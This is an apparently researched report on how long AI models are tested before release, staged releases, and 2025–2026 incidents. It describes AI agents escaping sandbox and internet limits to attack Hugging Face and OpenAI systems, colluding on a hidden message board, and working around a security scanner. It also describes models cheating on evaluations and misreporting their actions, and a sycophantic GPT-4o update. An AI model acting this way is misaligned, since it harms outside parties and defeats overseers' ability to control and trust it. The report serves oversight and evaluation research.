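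The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the minority of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been very far off. With only ten data points, an unlucky set of prompts can tilt the line. The team tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but the gap between a test and worldwide use can be much larger.

A bigger limitation is that the test prompts have to resemble the ones people will later send. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest getting realistic prompts from records of past use or a small trial release. They also got good results when testing whether models would choose actions such as seeking power, but only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

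The amount of work depends heavily on the evaluator's access to the model. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of one particular answer in a single pass. In a smaller experiment that relied on sampling instead, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, for a total of at least a million. The faster calculation, however, misses answers that give the same harmful information in different words.

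Other researchers estimate the probability of a single rare output directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, showed that two methods for doing this beat ordinary sampling on small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses sampling guided by a model's internal activity, and its estimates could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. An outside tester would need access to the model's internals to use that method.

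### A laboratory trial that outlasted its models

Some evidence takes longer to gather than developers take to replace a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

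The trial ran for 39 sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

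People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In a longer trial, this progress might have led to more completions. But between the second and eighth weeks, people using AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. A two-week study that relied on participants' opinions would have made the AI look more useful.

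During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1, and the organisers added both models to it. By the time they published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The European code's 20 business days would have covered about half of the laboratory sessions and left no time for recruiting, training or analysis.

A faster kind of test produced a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on questions and coding tasks done on a computer, and found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies measured different things, and AI may help with written problems long before it helps much with lab work. Developers who rely only on the faster test may overestimate the danger from beginners, so slower tests can give them grounds to release a model as well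 as to delay it.

A trial like this takes too long for an ordinary evaluation window, so it makes more sense to run one every year or so, separately from any launch. Developers could then use its results to interpret the quick tests on each new model. The weakness is that a new model might be better at exactly what earlier models struggled with in the last trial. In Hong's trial, for instance, the models often got genetic sequences wrong, and specialised systems have since reduced such errors.

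### Time pressure in software testing

Software engineers have run the kind of experiment that AI evaluators lack, and some of the results favour short deadlines. In a 2013 study by Mika Mäntylä and Juha Itkonen, 130 students tested software by hand, some with two hours and others with no time limit. Five testers with two hours each found 71% more defects between them than one tester with no limit, although both approaches took about ten hours of work in total.

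The group probably did better because different people notice different things. A developer with a fixed number of working hours might therefore do better with several teams for a week than one team for a month, provided that the tests already exist. Someone must also have time to sort through the reports, because the group produced more duplicate and invalid ones.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Mäntylä and other colleagues asked 54 people to review software requirements and write test cases, with and without time pressure. People under pressure worked more efficiently, by a large margin on the test cases. The researchers found no statistically significant drop in the quality of their work and no sign that the pressure demotivated them. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can help with simple, well-structured tasks.

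These results fit well-structured AI evaluations quite well, such as running a known benchmark or checking a safeguard against a list of known attacks. Neither experiment included an open-ended task like working out how to measure an ability that no earlier model had. Both studies also lasted only hours, so they don't show how months of pressure affect a team as one release follows another.

### How far automation replaces lost days

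OpenAI has said that automation makes its testing more efficient, and this is surely true of work that runs without human help. The time saved over a whole evaluation depends on how much work people still have to do. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 days, 10 of which are spent running tests. If automation makes the tests run ten times as fast, the evaluation still takes 11 days. Making them run a hundred times as fast instead would save less than one more day.

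AI systems can also take over some of the investigating. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built an agent to look for a hidden goal they had trained into a model. A single investigation found the goal about 13% of the time, and this rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. Much of this gain came from running more attempts at once, which takes computing power but few extra days. The agents had the advantage that there was a goal to find, whereas an evaluator of a new model has to work out whether a suspicious result means anything.

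Forecasts can help automated testers choose how to use their computing power. Jones and colleagues used their method to decide between a weaker model that could write many test prompts and a better model that could write fewer with the same computing power. Their forecasts were right about which option was more productive 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made a large difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

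Checking the results is harder to automate. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an AI monitor that scans long records of what models did and flags rule-breaking. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its output with cases people had found. The monitor can save a lot of reading, but people need to find out how much it misses. The institute still reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

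The institute can't avoid this work by asking the models what they did. When asked, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes presented it as allowed. Many also gave no sign of it in their visible reasoning. UK AISI warns that pressure to move fast may leave outside evaluators without time to do the checks a reliable result requires.

Automation probably makes up for many of the lost days when a new model resembles the last one and the old tests still work. It makes up for fewer when the model does something unexpected, because people then have to work out what happened and often write a new test.

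### When more runs do not help

Every model in UK AISI's analysis tried to cheat on some of its hacking tasks. Some searched the internet for the answers, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. The institute thinks a developer's training methods strongly influence how much a model cheats, so evaluators can't predict how much checking a new model will need from its ability alone.

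Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs, METR got three very different estimates of its time horizon, from about 11 hours to more than 270. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If METR had run those tasks again, the model might have cheated again. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often cheating happens, so rewriting them carefully might help more than repeating the runs. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based that judgement on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

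Evaluators also have too few long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. UK AISI has six hacking tasks of at least eight hours, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six every time, even with the smallest budget. Evaluators would learn very little about how much longer a task the model could handle by running these six another hundred times. UK AISI says it keeps the budget low for these measurements because success rates without a limit are too high to calculate a time horizon.

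New tasks take time to write and test on people, but evaluators can do this work between releases. It requires money and skilled staff more than early access to a particular model. A longer evaluation window would be a poor substitute for steady funding of new tests.

If a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, more runs of the same test will measure its behaviour under observation more precisely, but they won't show how it behaves elsewhere. NPR reported that OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment.

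Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not cheating to pursue a long-term goal, which would be a particularly worrying explanation. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It would worry more if a later model suddenly showed far less bad behaviour, because the model might have become better at hiding it.

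### What extra days buy by themselves

Access to a model's internals can matter more than additional days. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the fourth might have succeeded with more time. But all four had the same deadline, so the lack of time alone can't explain the difference.

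Charnock and colleagues distinguish several levels of access that explain why this might happen. An evaluator who can only exchange messages with a model has to guess which requests will reveal a problem. One who can train the model further on chosen data can better estimate the most it could do, and one who can examine its internal activity may find traces of behaviour that never appears in its answers. But deeper access makes it easier to steal the model or the developer's secrets, and setting it up safely takes staff time on both sides.

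More staff can help when the work is easy to divide, as the student testers showed, but helps less when each step depends on the result of the last. According to NPR, SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities, had agreed to a shortened window of five business days and had reduced the scope of its assessment. It got four days, which probably left little time for repeated rounds of experiments, however many people it had.

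That leaves fairly few tasks for which evaluators need calendar time, including long runs that can't be split, laboratory work with real materials, repeated rounds of designing and correcting a test, and checks on a repaired model. A developer that wants a shorter testing period could start by asking which of these a release requires. A minor update may require almost none, while a model with a new ability may require several.

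### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the effect of time by randomly assigning evaluation teams to test the same frozen model for one, four or eight weeks. The teams would need the same access and computing budget. The researchers could plant known flaws in the model, such as a hidden objective or a weakness in one safeguard, and count how many each team found. They could also count false alarms, since a team with more time might report fewer.

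If each team has five people throughout, teams with eight weeks work eight times as many hours as teams with one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of working hours from that of calendar time. A second comparison should therefore hold total hours constant, for example with eight people for one week and one person for eight weeks.

The main obstacle is finding enough teams. Suppose 30% of teams with a short testing window would find a particular planted flaw, and 60% of teams with a long window would. The experiment would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. NPR quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and most of them are busy testing new releases.

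The experiment would need fewer teams if each model had ten different planted flaws, as long as finding one did not lead straight to the others. It would also need fewer if each team tested several models with different deadlines. The organisers could use an older model with published weights, so that no company would have to delay a release or share its secrets. They could also give the task to hundreds of automated agents at little cost, although this would mainly show how agents use extra time. The first trial with human experts would probably have to be small, but it would still provide better evidence for a figure such as 20 business days than anyone has now.

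## What staged releases have shown

No developer has released matched models both in stages and all at once, so the best available evidence about early release comes from the histories of particular models. In a staged release, each step can serve as a small trial of the next. Each history is only one case, but still shows what the developer held back, what it learned between stages, and whether it could have refused to take the next step.

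### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions and at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the nine months that followed.

| Date | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | A research paper |
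| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people and programs learn to detect it |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A first report on the staged release |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and versions with more of them tended to write more reliably. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It wanted to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones, and to give the public time to become more suspicious of what they read. But it adopted the staged plan only in May, three months after first withholding the full model, according to MIT Technology Review, so the February release was not designed as the first step of a trial.

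Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found no direct misuse. Some people discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding. OpenAI attributed this discussion to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. By November some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had written any code.

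The scarcity of observed misuse during GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence that the full model was safe. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-sponsored groups, which are the most likely to have the means and motive, are very hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public also had only the smaller versions during most of this period. Spammers may have ignored those versions because their output was too poor to be useful, in which case we can infer little about the largest model from the spammers' lack of interest.

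Four outside research groups studied the model under special agreements that took a long time to negotiate. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, found that making the model larger brought diminishing returns in how well its text fooled people. This finding was more direct evidence about the next stage of release than a lack of discussion on a forum.

In August, OpenAI still thought that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 could change its plan to release the largest one. By November, withholding the largest version would have achieved less than in February, because larger language models had come out since August and students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University had each replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly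 to prove that it was possible. OpenAI went ahead with its release in November, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

In February, OpenAI did not know how soon others would catch up, and it could learn little about most replication attempts while they were under way. The delay gave researchers time to work on detecting generated text. It's hard to credit the delay with preventing much harm, since little harm appeared at any stage.

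### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and, from 2020, let customers use it through an online service. The company could now watch how people used a model, change its safeguards and cut off access. It came to call its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each one.

In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing weaker systems first gives people and governments time to adapt and lets developers correct mistakes while they are still fairly small. He argued that a company that kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system might have only one chance to get it right. But he said OpenAI would change its plans if continued releases gave too much help to malicious users or sped up an unsafe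 race.

Public use can reveal things that testers would struggle to find. In 2025, OpenAI discovered that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. Testing the finished model would not have shown how many people would do this.

The argument is less persuasive for a model that differs sharply from the last one. Experience with a chatbot may be of little use in judging an agent that can break into computer networks. Early release can also bring in money and attention that speed up development of the next model, in which case society gets less time to adapt than one would expect from the number of steps.

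### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

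Results on the prepared tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these concerns, but released it because trial users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

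By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

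Supporters of early release can point out that within three days, ordinary use revealed a fault that the prepared tests had missed, and that OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model on its own servers. An argument for longer testing is that experts had noticed something wrong before launch, but OpenAI identified the problem only after exposing a huge number of people to it. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

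The small trial was itself a staged release, and its results were misleading. OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' ratings, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. A longer trial with more users might have been just as misleading unless someone had examined the model's responses.

More days of testing would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to investigate the experts' unease. A ready-made test for sycophancy could probably have run in hours, but OpenAI first had to decide it needed one. It has since added such tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement, and planned to let volunteers try some updates at an earlier "alpha" stage.

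### Early access for defenders

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each staged access to models that are good at finding security flaws. Staging access lets the developer learn, and it also gives defenders time to fix software before attackers get the same help.

| Model | First access | Wider access | Restricted abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, April 2026 | The public got a different model, Fable 5, on 9 June | Mythos models stay with approved partners |
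| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, from 3 September 2026 | Paying users and developers, planned for the following days | Advanced cyber work begins with a small group of testers, then opens to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Governments and trusted partners in Google's Fairwind Program, announced 30 September 2026 | Developers and paying subscribers, 13 October | Vetted defenders get a version without cyber guardrails |

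Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model was "rolling out soon". According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google said that releasing such a capable model safely required a phased approach, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access scheme.

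The wider release that Kavukcuoglu announced came 13 days after the first announcement. Google had already said that paid API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, and it had set an introductory price. It could still have postponed the wider release, but it seems to have expected to go ahead. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Thirteen days is enough to fix an overactive filter but probably too short for most research of that kind.

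Google did publish more results by the second step. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Argon increased AI agents' internal code submissions by more than 35% and cut by nearly a third the number of changes engineers had to reverse. These figures are evidence that the model is useful, but a safety case would also need evidence such as how often testers got past the guardrails.

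Early users are also more likely to report some faults than others. A programmer whose legitimate work gets blocked will complain, but an attacker who finds a way past a safeguard has good reason not to report it. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and planned to adjust them. A developer that relies mainly on complaints will tend to loosen its safeguards without knowing how much misuse it has missed. Defenders who use a version without guardrails also can't show how well the public version's guardrails work.

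The developers themselves have reported most of the benefits so far. Google said the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers by 1 September.

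The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would have fixed about 26% after 13 days, 75% after 60 days, and 97% after five months. Safeguards on the public version can extend the head start until someone gets past them or a rival offers the same ability with weaker safeguards.

Rivals caught up at different speeds. Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. GPT-5.5, released later that month, did not match it. Axios reported on 9 April, according to Claw Times, that OpenAI was already preparing a restricted cybersecurity product for selected partners. Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level by September, and Google announced Argon four weeks after Astra's launch.

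Anthropic's partners probably had a lead of several months, while Astra's testers had a few weeks before Google's partners got a comparable tool. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched Astra on an index of general benchmarks, which is only indirect evidence that the two are equally good at hacking. Attackers may have gained less from this competition than the release dates suggest, because OpenAI and Google also restricted their models' most dangerous abilities.

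### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had withdrawn it from everyone by Friday. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. It also deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

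On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users.

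The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It concluded that the technique had not unlocked the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

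Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It says that government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, which is some independent support. But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it does not show that Kimi K2.7 matched Mythos 5 at hacking in general.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

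In its statement on the order, Anthropic objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow potential jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* The objection is reasonable if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic found. But officials could not be sure of that on 12 June, and waiting for a full analysis would have left the model in use even if the bypass was serious.

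Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With it, officials could decide more quickly whether to suspend a model, and a developer could argue its case before losing all its users.

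The suspension also shows that someone other than the developer can reverse a release. Ten days earlier, President Trump's executive order had set up voluntary reviews and left the final decision to developers. The government then used export controls, a much blunter power, to restrict a model that was already public. The bypass became known within three days of launch, so a somewhat longer outside test might have found it before release, though Anthropic and the government would still have had to agree on how serious it was.

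### Open weights

The government could not have suspended Fable 5 in this way if Anthropic had published its weights. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it. It also can no longer see how most people use the model, so it loses much of the information it would need for later steps.

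OpenAI twice delayed the open-weight model it planned to release in the summer of 2025. In June, Altman announced the first delay and attributed it to an unexpected research result. On 11 July, he postponed the model again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once it had released them.

OpenAI then tested what a malicious user might do with the model by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In April the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had done this kind of testing only for older, less capable models. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework, and it published the original model's weights on 5 August. The second delay added about three and a half weeks, which OpenAI used for work it could not usefully do after release.

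Published weights help outside researchers, who can examine a model's internals and test it without the developer's permission. A developer can try to keep some of the benefits of staging by hosting a model first and publishing the weights later. Stability AI started this way in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner with early access makes a premature release more likely.

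### When a step is informative

A developer learns from a release step only if harm is likely to occur during it and the developer would notice. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 user-days. If 1,000 early users try the model for 13 days, there is about a 12% chance that any of them encounters the fault. If the developer then releases the model to 100 million daily users, about 1,000 will encounter it on the first day. A small group can find common faults, but if its members find no problems, that is little evidence against rare ones.

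Some harms are also hard to detect at any scale of release. Users could see the flattery in GPT-4o, and many complained. Someone using a model to plan a biological attack would hide it, and the first visible sign might be the attack itself. For such risks, a trial with no visible misuse is barely more reassuring than OpenAI's quiet forums in 2019, so most of the evidence has to come from testing before release.

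The developer must also be able to limit the damage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, so an early mistake did fairly little harm to most users. Rolling back a model would not retrieve stolen data or repair a damaged power grid. Early access to a model that can cause such damage makes sense only if the developer can trust the people who get it and contain what the model does.

A staged release needs someone with the authority and the willingness to refuse the next step. Developers sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But they also choose who gets early access, and testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the early users instead. That would make honest reports more likely, though the board would need further powers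 to stop a release.

A developer could also state in advance which findings would stop the next step. OpenAI did this loosely in August 2019. It named misuse and partners' findings as possible reasons to change its plan, but didn't specify how much misuse or which findings. A more precise condition, such as any confirmed universal jailbreak during the first month, would let outsiders check whether the company had kept to it.

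## Incidents during development and the pauses of 2026

A longer wait before release does not protect anyone from what a model does while its developer is still training and testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety evaluation. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a longer evaluation window before launch would have made no difference. After this incident and a smaller one in September, OpenAI paused parts of its work, and industry leaders argued publicly about whether everyone should slow down.

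### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know how capable its models were so that it could choose safeguards for them. It ran the test without the protections its public products use.

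OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some tasks were impossible because the given flaw offered no way in. The agents rarely gave up, and many of those stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among these 198.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but by 8 July the agents had got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and took over a customer's application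 on Modal, a cloud platform. They then attacked OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and they seem to have been looking mainly for information about how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

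Two of these investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the account of that comes from the company.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the security team removed the access it knew about.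 OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

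OpenAI therefore had plenty of time, nearly eight weeks, between the first sighting and the final alert. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board, and the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on these evaluations. More days of the same testing would only have given the agents longer to explore. The restart on 7 July looks hasty in hindsight, though neither report says that a deadline caused it. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the attack among 80 incidents and alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test these claims.

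The incident also exposes a conflict between running a capability test safely and measuring accurately what a model can do. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. But a test with every protection switched on may underestimate what a model can do for someone who bypasses those protections. Evaluators can keep the test realistic and still lower the risk by isolating the agents better and monitoring them as they work.

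### What stopped, and what resumed

OpenAI had already paused one model's internal deployment for safety reasons. In a July post, it described how the model, which was built for long tasks, deliberately worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions and turned such incidents into new evaluations. Prototype-first development is supposed to work this way, with internal use exposing faults that the developer can then test for, but OpenAI's own systems were at risk in the meantime.

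The pauses after the Hugging Face incident were much broader.

| Date | What the developer stopped or postponed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 July | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI restored the work case by case |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
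| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The pause lasted two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The hold ended on 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| After 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
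| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | The delay was still in force in early December |

OpenAI's August pauses had two separate causes, the attack and concerns about Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. In this case, the framework changed the schedule before release, based on preliminary results.

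The largest run stayed on hold while OpenAI did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company does not say how much money or how many days the whole effort took. Its later *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, six days before Astra's release began.

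On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

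Pauses of this kind do not automatically give evaluators more time. OpenAI's halts covered evaluations as well as training, and Anthropic stopped all external cyber evaluations for a while. If a company keeps its release date, a two-week pause in testing shortens the evaluation window by two weeks. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first.

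By early December, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models and released a new flagship. Anthropic was still holding back its next pretraining run. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had made this decision independently of any security incident. OpenAI had paused in response to particular dangers, whereas Anthropic wanted more time before it had a new model to worry about.

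### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the September pause, which concerned other models.

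Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. It is therefore a slightly weaker example of restraint than it appeared in the headlines. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and safety staff wanted to hold back. OpenAI faced roughly that choice with the flattering GPT-4o update and got it wrong.

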